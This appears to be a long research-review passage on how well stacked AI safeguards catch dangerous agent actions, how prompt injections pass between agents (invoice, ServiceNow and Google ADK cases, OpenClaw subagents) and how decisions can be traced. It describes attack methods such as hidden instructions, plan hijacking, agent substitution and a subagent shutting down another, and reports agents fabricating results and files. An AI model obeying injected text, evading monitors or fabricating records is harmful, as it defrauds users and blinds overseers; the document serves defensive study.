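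A layer's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang took each of the four possible panels of three judges and counted how many of the panel's misses a further layer would catch. Across the four panels, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22, although the two had similar miss rates when tested alone. Yang then added a pack of cloud-security rules to the rule layer, which lowered its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The improved layer still caught the same 86, because at least one judge on each panel had already caught each additional attack it detected. The crude blocklist, which missed most attacks when tested alone, caught nine of the panels' misses.

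Vendors usually advertise how accurate a checker is on its own. A company that already has a judge and is buying a checker to add to it needs to know how often the checker catches what the judge misses.

### Limits of Yang's result

Yang also built the rule layer, which *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes as part of an open-source tool of the same name, with commercial licences available on request. All three sets of actions come from the same project. Yang tuned the rules on the first set of 300, and when an action in the second set of 630 exposed a missing rule, the project team added one. Yang therefore has an interest in the result, and the rule layer has an advantage in these tests, although Yang is unusually open about both and lists seven conclusions withdrawn during the analysis.

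The rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of the first two sets, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third, which covers areas the rules don't target, such as cloud permissions and software supply chains. A follow-up report, *AgentTrust* (2026), describes such rules as precise on the threats they were written for but limited in a way that writing more rules can't fix. If a layer misses half of all attacks, it also lets through half of the attacks another layer misses, even when the two layers fail independently.

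The home advantage seems to have had less effect on independence. When Yang reran the second set with the unpatched rules, the scores for pairs of rules and judges barely changed. Yang also tested the layers on another team's collection of 598 dangerous code snippets, where every layer missed most cases. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of rules and judges scored between 0.43 and 0.49 on this collection, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own data. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. A rule layer therefore still complemented a judge better than another judge did, but their protection no longer multiplied almost perfectly, as it had in the first example.

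Yang did not establish independence on the original data either. Failing to find a correlation is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, especially with so few shared misses. For the rule layer and Opus, the 95% interval for n in the first example runs from 1.72 to 2.48. None of the four rule-judge pairs passed the formal test Yang had set in advance, which required the odds ratio between two layers' misses to lie within a factor of two of independence.

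It is also unclear why the judges fail together. They might share a blind spot from similar training, or some actions might be hard for any model to assess. To separate these explanations, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty could explain between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' excess overlap, depending on which layers supplied the score and how Yang counted "review". The misses are the same either way, but the remedies differ. Using a judge with different training might fix a shared blind spot, while actions that are hard for every model require another kind of check or more information.

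Five conclusions changed depending on whether "review" counted as a catch. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person for review, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the best of the four judges, if those count as catches, and an ordinary 9.8% if they don't. The choice also changed how strongly its errors correlated with those of other judges, how much it seemed to gain from coming from another company, how many misses it caught as a fourth judge, and how clearly stacks with rules beat stacks of judges alone. Counting "review" as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better every time. Not counting it seems the safer default for most companies, given how few dangerous commands the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught.

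Yang requested Opus 5 throughout the study, but Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches, and usually only a field in the log showed the change. Both worked examples include this mixture. Yang then repeated the test with fixed versions of older Claude models. Individual miss rates changed considerably, with Opus missing 72 dangerous actions instead of 59, but the contrast between the two kinds of pair remained. Under the strict count, pairs of judges scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and pairs of a judge and the rules scored between 1.88 and 2.18.

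The most serious limitation of Yang's study for prompt injection is that the actions were written in advance, and nobody revised one after seeing it blocked. Attackers have defeated published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their text to the defence. Yang therefore warns against treating an n near 2 as protection from someone looking for actions that every layer misses.

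### Stacks under an adapting attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), an August preprint, did use attackers that adapt. It studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to produce content it should refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Two filters checked for odd wording, a guard model classified prompts and replies, and two probes monitored Vicuna's internal activity. The other two were a system prompt that encouraged refusal and a method that answered several scrambled copies of each prompt and took the majority response. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search tried to find a prompt that would beat each safeguard.

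For the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These values alone are weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because repeated attacks on the same unprotected model agreed about as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack several times against the chat model without safeguards, using different random starting points, and compared which of the 100 requests succeeded each time. The average φ between two such runs was 0.620. Five pairs of safeguards scored higher, but by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the average differed by as much as 0.094.

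The correlation probably arises because the model complies easily with some harmful requests and resists others, whatever safeguards surround it. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that this difference accounts for 71% of the correlation. A high φ between two safeguards is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms have something in common, and the same is true for Yang's judges. Yang's finding about the rule layer is harder to explain by differences in difficulty. If the same actions were hard for every kind of checker, the rules and the judges would have tended to miss the same ones, but in the pooled data they didn't.

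Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked complete stacks. They left the guard model out of one stack because it blocked so much that the other layers hardly mattered. Attacks on each of the remaining six safeguards alone succeeded between 65% and 75% of the time. Multiplying those rates predicts that about 14% of attacks would get past all six. Counting only the requests on which every safeguard had failed when attacked alone gives a more careful estimate of 47%. The actual rate was 57%. The six layers together still did better than the best of them alone, at 65%, but they took far more resources to run for a modest gain. None of the four pairs they attacked as a stack did better than its stronger member.

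The guard model seemed to be the exception when the attack assembled prompts from stock sentences. It flagged those sentences as suspicious and cut attack success from 74% to 3%. But when a language model rephrased the requests until they looked harmless, attacks got past the guard 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

These results come from small, old models and from single prompts to a chatbot, so the percentages don't transfer to current agents. A repeat on Llama 2, another model from 2023, gave lower rates, but the careful estimate was again too low. It put the success rate of attacks on the six-layer stack at 1.3%, and the actual rate was 6.3%. Builders can avoid relying on such estimates by attacking the whole stack as it will run.

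### How false alarms add up

If any layer can block an action, a harmful action has to get past all of them, but so does a harmless one. Two independent layers with false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂ together block a harmless action with probability

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

When each layer's false-alarm rate is small, the combined rate is close to their sum. Five independent layers that each wrongly stop 2% of legitimate payments would together stop 9.6% of them. A company that pays 1,000 genuine invoices a month would have about 96 held up, perhaps to catch a single fraudulent one. Someone then has to review them, and will probably tire as Anthropic's testers did.

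Correlated false alarms are helpful because two layers that flag the same harmless actions cause fewer interruptions than two that flag different ones. On 246 harmless actions, Yang found that the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge raised 17 false alarms each, six of them on the same actions. Together they flagged 28 actions, while independent layers would have flagged about 33. The GPT-5.5 and Claude judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules. A layer that makes different mistakes from the others is therefore the most useful for catching attacks, but it can also disrupt ordinary work the most.

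False alarms can rise further when layers interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each of their seven safeguards separately on the same 100 harmless prompts. Between 8% and 39% of the prompts got no answer, including the 8% that Vicuna refused without any safeguard. Across these separate tests, 60 of the 100 prompts were stopped by at least one safeguard. The full stack stopped 83, including 23 that every safeguard had let through on its own. Some safeguards change what the model reads or how it responds, so the next safeguard receives different input than it would alone. The stack also refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts in a second set.

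A builder can reduce false alarms by blocking an action only when two layers agree, because both must wrongly flag a harmless action to block it. But an attacker then needs to fool only one layer instead of both. Claude Code's two-stage classifier works this way. Its slower stage can overrule the quick filter, so the classifier blocks far fewer harmless actions than the filter alone but misses more harmful ones.

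## How injected instructions pass from one agent to the next

Agents in a pipeline work one after another, and each depends on what the previous one wrote, unlike stacked checks, which all inspect the same action. In the invoice example, the false account number passed from the reader agent to the payment agent this way.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, model a pipeline as a composition of functions. If n agents work in turn on a task τ, the output is

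y = aₙ(aₙ₋₁(… a₂(a₁(τ)) …))

The first agent in a pipeline receives the task, and each later agent receives its predecessor's output. If the pipeline has parallel branches, an agent may receive several outputs. When a reader agent summarizes an invoice that contains a hidden passage, the payment agent sees only the summary and proposes a transfer based on it. The summary is a few lines of text that don't show which words came from the hidden passage. The payment agent's instructions are to act on the summary, so it treats whatever the reader agent accepted from the passage as the reader agent's own work.

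A hand-off can also remove an injection. A reader agent that has to fill in four fields may drop a stray instruction. If each hand-off preserved the injected text with an independent probability of 80%, the text would survive five hand-offs about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An attacker can raise that probability by including an instruction to copy the text into the output. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes such self-replicating prompts.

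An injected instruction can affect later agents even if it never reaches them. Once an agent has followed the instruction and put a false account number in its summary, later agents will pass the number on as part of their normal task. A filter that looks for injected commands would find none in the summary.

Agents may also be more likely to follow malicious instructions from another agent than from a web page. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which models complied with every malicious request from another agent, including models that resisted the same injection when it reached them directly. Newer models may be less likely to comply.

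### Three boundaries and the confused deputy

Bappy and colleagues describe three boundaries that current pipelines generally fail to check.

The content boundary separates data from instructions. If C_data is the set of tokens retrieved from outside and C_instr is the set of tokens the operator issued as instructions, the boundary holds when

C_data ∩ C_instr = ∅

Agents should not treat any retrieved text as an instruction. The reader agent breaks this rule when it obeys the hidden passage in the invoice.

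The delegation boundary separates a plan from what the agents do. If a planner declares the steps π and the agents carry out the steps π̂, the boundary holds when π̂ = π. In most frameworks the plan is only text in a model's context, and the orchestrator accepts the planner's report that the steps are complete without checking it. If the company's plan included a comparison with the supplier file, a message that falsely reported the comparison as finished could lead the orchestrator to skip it. Strict equality would be too rigid for many tasks, because an agent that finds a page missing has to change its plan. A practical rule would probably need to define which changes are allowed.

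The identity boundary separates a legitimate agent from anything else that answers in its place. Frameworks often identify an agent by its position in the pipeline, so whatever replies when the orchestrator calls the judge counts as the judge. Retries are particularly vulnerable because nothing confirms that the same agent answers when the orchestrator repeats a failed call. To enforce this boundary, the software would have to verify each agent's own credential.

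Single agents can have a similar problem with identity. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) covers a July paper on attacks that forge facts an agent relies on. In one, a GitHub comment carries a false author line that makes it appear to come from a project maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. In another, a proposed code change contains a fake record of a check the agent never ran, and the agent then judges the code safe. In both cases the developer still had to approve the dangerous step, but the agent's explanation was based on the forged facts. A pipeline that identifies senders only by a line of text could have this weakness at every hand-off.

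A failure at any of these boundaries can produce a confused deputy, which is a privileged program or agent that an unprivileged party gets to act on its behalf. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Hardy. The attacker in the invoice example has no access to the company's bank account, but the payment agent does. The bank's software confirms that the payment agent is authorized to make transfers but doesn't check whose wishes the agent is carrying out.

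### An attack on a ten-agent pipeline

In their August preprint, Bappy and colleagues first examined 147 traces of agent runs that had not been attacked. The traces came from TRAIL, a collection in which people had labelled 836 errors. The researchers looked for errors that an attacker could provoke, that recurred at the same point in several runs, and that spread beyond the step where they began. They found 452 such errors in 108 of the traces, sorted them into four classes, and then staged an attack of each kind on their own pipeline.

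| Attack class | Boundary | Unattacked traces with a matching error | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through retrieved content | Content | 102 (69.4%) | The text travels at least two hops without being flagged | 0.61–0.72 |
| Consensus poisoning, such as a forged review verdict | Delegation | 78 (53.1%) | The orchestrator accepts the result without verification | 0.79–0.83 |
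| Plan hijacking, such as a false signal that the task is finished | Delegation | 56 (38.1%) | Compliance with the plan falls below 0.5 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Agent substitution | Identity | 77 (52.4%) | Later agents accept and forward the impostor's message | 0.76–0.78 |

The trace counts are weaker evidence of prompt injection than they look. Bappy and colleagues' example of the first class is an agent that claimed to have found something with its search agent when it had run no search. It made the result up, and no retrieved text was involved. An attacker might be able to provoke the same error, but the 69.4% figure does not measure how often prompt injection occurred. The agent-substitution class includes many cases where an agent repeated a failed tool call without checking that the same endpoint answered. These errors were most common in the programming tasks, which used only one agent and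 so had no second agent to impersonate.

The records come from two benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-Bench Lite, although the paper calls them "production traces". All 147 traces received a perfect security score under TRAIL's criteria. Bappy and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations can't detect these vulnerabilities, but the scores may have been correct, since nobody had attacked the runs.

For the attacks, they built a pipeline with five layers:

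1. An orchestrator receives the task and routes the work.
2. A planner divides it into parts.
3. Two researchers, an analyst and a coder work in parallel.
4. A reviewer checks that the work follows the plan, and a critic checks its consistency and confidence.
5. A summariser writes the result, and a validator makes a final consistency check.

The pipeline ran on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn, and each attack was tested in three increasingly strong versions. Without an attack, the pipeline got 80% of tasks right. Accuracy fell under every attack, most sharply with injection through retrieved content and least under agent substitution, where the later reviewers seem to have filtered out some of the false messages.

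Injected content and poisoned verdicts passed through four to six hand-offs between agents. Plan hijacking averaged fewer than two because it stopped the later agents from running.

Once an attack had succeeded, the pipeline rarely recovered. The best recovery rate was 0.22, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under agent substitution. For retrieved content and plan hijacking, the rate was below 0.10 with every model. This is a poor result for a pipeline with three checking agents, although none of them was specifically assigned to look for injections. Bappy and colleagues also didn't test the kind of dedicated classifier that Anthropic puts around its agents. A consistency check would help little with the invoice, because the false account number is the same in the summary and the proposed transfer.

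The numbers should be read with some caution because the paper calls injection through retrieved content the "most effective" attack, although that attack has the lowest success rates of the four. The description would fit the loss of accuracy better. Any ranking of the attacks is also doubtful because the definitions of success differ.

The number of runs is unclear too. Twenty tasks, three versions of each attack, four attack classes and three models give 720 runs, but the paper reports 1,080. It also reports 90 runs without an attack, but 20 tasks and three models would give 60. Both reported totals would fit 30 tasks, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

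### Architecture or model?

Bappy and colleagues conclude that a pipeline's vulnerability depends on its architecture and doesn't change with the model, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. If it were true, a company would gain little security by paying for a better model.

According to the paper, success rates differed by at most 0.07 between models but by 0.25 between attack classes, almost four times as much. But its rates for retrieved content range from 0.61 to 0.72 across models, a difference of 0.11, which reduces the ratio to little more than two. Part of the difference between attack classes could also come from measuring success in four different ways.

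They also make a formal argument, in which they define an attack's success rate as the probability that a boundary check fails on a message in the pipeline, and point out that the formula has no term for the model. That omission follows from their definition. The probability of a failed check can still depend on the models, because the models write the messages.

Success rates in the experiment varied by model, which they would not do if the formula were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust across attack types, followed by Kimi K2.5 and then GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini performed best when there was no attack. Tests on single agents, such as Gray Swan's public competition, have found larger relative differences between models.

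The experiment also used only one pipeline design, so it couldn't measure how much the design mattered. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) varied the design of a six-agent system under 14 kinds of attack and reports far fewer successful injections after adding architectural defences. This is evidence that architecture matters, but not that the choice of model is unimportant.

If a message contains nothing that proves who sent it, even an excellent model can only guess the sender from the message alone, though it might notice that something looks odd. Training can, however, make a model much less likely to obey an instruction in a web page. A better model may therefore reduce the number of successful attacks while leaving open some routes that only a change in the system's design can close.

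### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Agents in its AI product, Now Assist, can find and call each other without anyone arranging them in a fixed workflow. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni published a demonstration by its researcher Aaron Costello in which this feature let a low-privileged user obtain a confidential record:

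1. The user could create help-desk tickets but could not read other people's. He created one with an injection in its description field.
2. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket. This agent's normal job was to read tickets and summarise them.
3. The injection redirected the agent to a task that required reading another ticket and changing a record.
4. The platform searched for an agent that could help and found one that manages records.
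5. The record-management agent copied the confidential ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket, where he could read them.

By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, which here was the administrator, not the user who wrote the injection. ServiceNow's access rules correctly stopped the low-privileged user from opening the confidential ticket himself. They didn't stop the record-management agent because it was acting with the administrator's authority, which makes it a confused deputy. In other tests, Costello used the same approach to give a user the administrator role and to email data out.

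ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on during the attack but didn't stop it. Verifying the agents' identities wouldn't have stopped it either, because both agents were genuine. The content boundary failed when a ticket's description was treated as an instruction, and the delegation boundary failed when other tickets were read and changed after a request to categorise just one.

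Three default settings made the recruitment possible. Both language models available to customers supported agent discovery, agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and agents could discover newly published agents on their team. AppOmni adds that such attacks work only when the agents' tools can run without supervision. It recommends requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email, and putting agents with different duties in separate teams. Separate teams limit which agents the first agent can recruit, but they don't prevent an injection from misleading the first agent.

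ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because it was expected behaviour rather than a bug. AppOmni's post advertises its own product for monitoring agents, but ServiceNow's reply makes the account more credible. The post shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate.

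### What a subagent inherits

Some agents, such as Claude Code, create subagents to do parts of a job. In a May 2026 preprint, Cai and colleagues assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent and examine what passes to the subagents it creates. They mainly study OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent.

When an OpenClaw agent creates a subagent that can hold its own conversation, the subagent receives a copy of the parent's memory, including the chat history and tool settings. It can also fall back on the parent's login credentials. In Cai and colleagues' notation, parent a and child b start with

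m(b) = m(a)

If every new subagent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, one injection in the main agent's memory reaches all of that agent's descendants, and the attacker doesn't have to repeat it. Cai and colleagues treat this as the worst case, because a subagent that starts with a short prompt for a single task inherits only what that prompt contains.

In one test, researchers gave the main agent a rule to read a certain file whenever a keyword appeared. They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they used the keyword with the subagent, it read the file and reported the contents, although nobody had given it the rule directly. The rule was harmless, but an attacker's instruction could be passed on in the same way.

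Inherited permissions make this more dangerous. OpenClaw subagents receive every available tool except four for managing sessions, whatever their role. In another demonstration, a subagent ran a disguised program and set it to start again at the next login. Cai and colleagues had switched on command-line access for the experiment, so the installation wasn't entirely default, but OpenClaw didn't limit the subagent to the tools its task required.

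The copied memory also goes out of date. If the user notices the injection and removes it from the main agent, existing subagents still have the old copy. They may also miss a later correction, such as an order to stop. Checks can become outdated too. In one test, the main agent read a shared file, found it marked safe and recorded it as verified. A subagent then changed the marking to "compromised", but the main agent's record still listed the file as safe. A reviewer agent's approval could likewise apply to a version of a document that no longer exists.

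Subagents could also shut each other down. Cai and colleagues asked a subagent that reported Bitcoin prices to terminate another that tracked them. It did, although it hadn't created the other subagent and had no authority over it. A compromised subagent could have used the same method to shut down one that was checking it for attacks.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the vulnerabilities with five more models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Unlike Bappy and colleagues, they also compared different designs. Two other open-source frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, give subagents a prompt for their role instead of the parent's full memory, so subagents inherit less. Neither has the kind of long-lived subagent that carried out the termination attack. Both still leave subagents with outdated information, and neither formally limits tools by role, although Hermes asks the user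 to confirm some critical commands. This comparison is better evidence that design matters, but each attack is a single demonstration with no success rate. Cai and colleagues think the two frameworks are safer mainly because they have fewer features, so the advantage could disappear as features are added.

Cai and colleagues propose fixing a subagent's permissions when its parent creates it. A central registry would record which tools each role allows, and a parent couldn't grant a permission it didn't have. The subagent would receive only the parts of memory suited to its role, and it would learn from a shared log when the parent had withdrawn something. They explain how these measures should block each attack, but they don't report tests of a working version. The memory filter would also depend on accurate labels, so an injection labelled as ordinary task information would still get through.

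### Evidence from real systems

All of these attacks took place in laboratories or in demonstrations by security firms. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 in which criminals harmed an organisation by passing an injection from one of its agents to another. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because companies often keep security incidents private, and a victim without good records might see a harmful action without realising that it began with another agent.

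Attackers are at least trying the first step, which is to plant instructions where an agent may read them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes evidence from Google and the security firm Forcepoint of hidden instructions for AI agents on live web pages. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August 2026.

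Injection attempts also occur where agents mainly read each other's posts. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a self-published master's paper, classified about 10% of items (13,799 of 137,014) on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as containing injections. It counts attempts, whether or not any agent obeyed them. The paper also reports a rate of 18.85% for an earlier sample, but its own counts of 4,209 injections in 47,735 items give 8.8%.

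Confirmed incidents involving agents have often come through software that the agents trusted, with no need for one agent to persuade another. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers a catalogue of vulnerabilities and breaches from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. One entry concerns LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. A version with a backdoor was online for three hours in March 2026, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. The catalogue also includes a malicious connector that began copying data after fifteen harmless versions.

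The closest case to a real cross-agent attack comes from a live Google project, the public code repository for its Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build their own agents. In *I'll Just Call You*, a report for Pillar Security, Lisichkin (2026) claims to present the first practical example of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Researchers found and demonstrated the weakness, so this was not a criminal attack, but it involved a working system that Pillar hadn't built for the purpose.

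*«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, describes an attack that passed from one agent to another. A public agent handled bug reports and code changes submitted by anyone. A second agent had more privileges and was supposed to respond only to the project's maintainers. But the public agent used a project member's access token, so GitHub treated its comments as that member's. An injection in a submitted change could make the public agent post a comment that started the privileged one, because the identity check covered only the account and not which agent was using it. Pillar's researchers said that a separate account for the public agent could have prevented most of the attack.

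The researchers showed that an attacker could steal a token with permission to alter proposed changes. Google pointed out that the repository didn't merge code automatically, so an attacker would still have had to persuade a maintainer to accept the malicious change. Google declined to pay a reward because the attack relied on deceiving a person, but it tightened the repository's security. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, adds that Google deleted the vulnerable workflows.

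The attack could also have made the malicious change look properly reviewed. In the repository's history, it would have appeared that a person had asked for a review and that Gemini had examined and approved the code. The request would actually have come from the public agent acting on the attacker's text, without any maintainer asking for it.

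## What tracing a decision requires and what each layer removes

Like the maintainers of that repository, the company in the invoice example has to rely on its records when its supplier asks why the €18,400 never arrived. Staff can see that the pipeline sent the money to another account, but they need to find out why.

Traceability means that someone can later use records to reconstruct a decision chain, the sequence of inputs, messages, verdicts and permissions that led to an action. The idea is older than AI agents. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) cites an international software standard that defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between items, such as a requirement and the test that verified it. Under a design principle from NIST, the US standards institute, it should also be possible to trace a security-relevant action to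 the entity on whose behalf a program takes it.

Transparency and observability are easy to confuse with traceability. Transparency is openness about how a system works in general. The company could publish a diagram of its pipeline and name every model in it without keeping any record of this payment. Observability is the ability to follow a system's internal activity through the data it produces. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) recommends structured records of the whole path from a person's goal to an agent's action, but a system can be observable without keeping them. An engineer could watch the judge approve a payment on a dashboard that saves nothing.

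Explainability is the ability to give an understandable reason for a decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) requires an explanation to contain enough information for others to verify and dispute it, since a plausible explanation can be wrong. For agents, *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) cites calls for explanations that also cover who influenced a decision, when and how, which brings explainability close to traceability. Accountability means that a person or organisation must answer for the outcome. Jenkins and colleagues argue that accountability depends on traceability, but the records alone don't settle who should answer. They could show exactly how the money left the company and still leave open whether the software vendor or the finance department should bear the loss.

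### What a reconstruction must establish

A full reconstruction of the payment has to answer five questions:

1. Which component acted? The reader agent, the payment agent, the judge and the orchestrator all handled the payment.
2. What input did it receive? Investigators need the exact text, because a later description may omit the part that mattered.
3. Under whose authority did it act? The company authorised the payment agent to make transfers, but nobody there asked it to use a new account.
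4. Which rule or model version produced the result?
5. Which earlier item made the difference? An item made the difference if the outcome would have changed without it.

The version is easy to overlook. Yang's tests showed that the model that answers may not be the one the user requested. Azarang examined the public documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software or running models and agents. By default, none recorded a single identifier computed from the model version, instructions, tools and settings, which would change whenever any of them did. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 offered version numbers by default, but behind labels that someone can later reassign to a different version. Documentation can omit features, so these findings are better evidence of what vendors describe than of what their software can do.

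Suppose that the company's log contains the following entries:

| Time | Component | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Reader agent | Opens the invoice file |
| 09:14:09 | Reader agent | Sends a summary with the supplier, goods, amount and account, and a note that somebody has already confirmed the change of account |
| 09:14:11 | Payment agent | Proposes a transfer of €18,400 to that account |
| 09:14:15 | LLM judge | Returns "approve" |
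| 09:14:16 | Orchestrator | Releases the payment |

The log records every event and the component responsible for it, but not why the judge approved the payment. The judge may have relied on the note about the confirmation. The summary omits the note's source, which could have been a colleague, an email or the supplier file. The note actually came from the invoice that requested payment to the new account, so there was no independent evidence for that account.

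Opening the invoice might not help, because the passage is hidden. An investigator would see the supplier's usual account number and might conclude that the reader agent had made a mistake. To find the injection, the investigator would need the text that the software extracted from the file and gave to the reader agent.

### What hand-offs remove

The reader agent lost the source when it paraphrased the invoice. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains that a claim can survive such a step while later components lose the ability to tell outside data from an authorised policy. Examining the wording afterwards can't recover a discarded source. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that it also becomes harder to tell which claims an agent inherited and which it added.

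Losing this information can change the verdict as well as the record. In a test that involved no attacker, Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave checking models 40 risky actions, each with a note about authorisation. One version of the note attributed the claim that the action was authorised to a planning agent and marked it as unverified. Another stated only that the action was authorised. Without the attribution and the warning, approval rose from 5% to 60% with Llama 3.1 8B, from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5 14B and from 6% to 98.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

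Hu then used a summariser and a memory compressor to shorten the marked notes. Three checking models had approved at most 5% of the risky actions when the warning was intact, but they approved between 57% and 81% after the notes were shortened. With a better summariser, some wording about verification survived 98% of the time, but the models still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. One possible reason is that a caveat can become separated from the claim it qualifies.

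The tests used hand-written cases and mostly small, older models. Some models, such as Mistral 7B, approved every risky action even with the warning present. The three models in the pipeline test refused between 47% and 100% of legitimate requests when they saw the warning.

A paraphrase can also keep a fact but change what follows from it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied hand-offs in which a reviewer correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing approval. After simulated compression over several hops, 97.2% of the hand-offs no longer treated it as a reason to stop, and the next agent chose a forbidden action 31.9% of the time. In another test, a reminder to check authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the hand-offs remained defective. Someone auditing only the final actions would have found almost nothing wrong.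 The tasks were synthetic, and the baseline instructions told the acting agent that caveats need not stop it, so the rates of forbidden action partly reflect those instructions.

Agents can also lose text that no longer fits in their context, such as the prohibitions that Claude Code may drop from long sessions. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that the reasons for authorising an action often exist only in prompts and working context, which the software discards after the task. Investigators may then have a complete list of tool calls but no record of the permission that was supposed to justify them.

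The judge's verdict leaves a different kind of gap because the reason for it was never logged. The judge could have returned "approve" because it accepted the note about the confirmation or because it ignored the account number, so the company doesn't know whether to repair the summary or replace the judge.

Asking the judge for a reason helps only partly, because a model generates its explanation as more text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the verdict. Solozobov warns that a model may cite a constraint that had no effect on its output, and recommends backing stated reasons with checks by ordinary code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (August 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They accept that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, but still consider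 it one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decision.

An investigator could instead run the judge again. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the judge approves this transfer 90% of the time with the note about the confirmation and 60% of the time without it. One rerun without the note would probably still end in approval, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the note had no effect. Estimating its effect takes many reruns with and without the note, which require the rest of the original input and the same model version. The provider may no longer offer that version.

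The company may be unable to get some of the records. If the judge runs on an outside provider's service, the company can store what it sent and what came back, but Solozobov notes that it can't compel the provider to disclose what happened in between. Reid and colleagues describe a similar gap between organisations, whose logs and identity records aren't compatible by default. For the invoice, the supplier's email provider might have a record of who altered the file, and the bank has a record of who owns the account, but the company controls neither.

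### When an injected agent writes the record

The reader agent's summary is both a message to the payment agent and the log's only description of the invoice, so a successful injection gives the attacker control over part of the record. The log entry accurately records what the reader agent sent, but the confirmation it mentions never happened. Protecting the log against later changes wouldn't help, because the false claim was in the entry from the start.

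The agent may also leave no trace of the injection. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can condense hostile text into a memory that still triggers the action the attacker wanted but omits the malicious wording and its source.

False records can also spread without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which several agents organised an event together. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it.

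For the invoice, the company could have the surrounding software log the extracted text before the reader agent receives it. The agent could not alter that copy if it had no write access to the log.

### Oversight illegibility

Even with good records of each agent, people may struggle to work out what the whole system did. Reid and colleagues call this problem "oversight illegibility". It arises mainly because the reasoning behind a decision is spread across several agents' contexts and messages, and no single log contains all of it. They distinguish it from "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review them. A company that pays five invoices a day could have time to review each one and still be unable to follow how its pipeline reached a decision.

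The framework gives three reasons why an investigation may fail to find a cause. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but make the decisive step hard to identify. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm arose from many actions that were each reasonable. In the invoice case, the decisive step is the reader agent's obedience to the hidden passage. If the log kept only the summary, the record would be incomplete. If it also kept the extracted text, the step could be found, but only if someone noticed one sentence among everything else the pipeline had stored.

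Reid and colleagues recommend testing the review process by giving reviewers finished workflows and measuring how accurately and quickly they reconstruct what happened. This test would measure traceability more directly than counting log entries.

They also recommend paraphrasing messages between agents to disrupt hidden signals. This could make reconstruction harder, because it changes wording that an investigator may need. A company that paraphrases messages should also keep the originals.

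### The approver who reads a summary

The company might add an employee who approves each transfer. If the approval screen shows only the proposed transfer and the reader agent's summary, the employee has the same evidence as the judge and is effectively one more layer in the pipeline.

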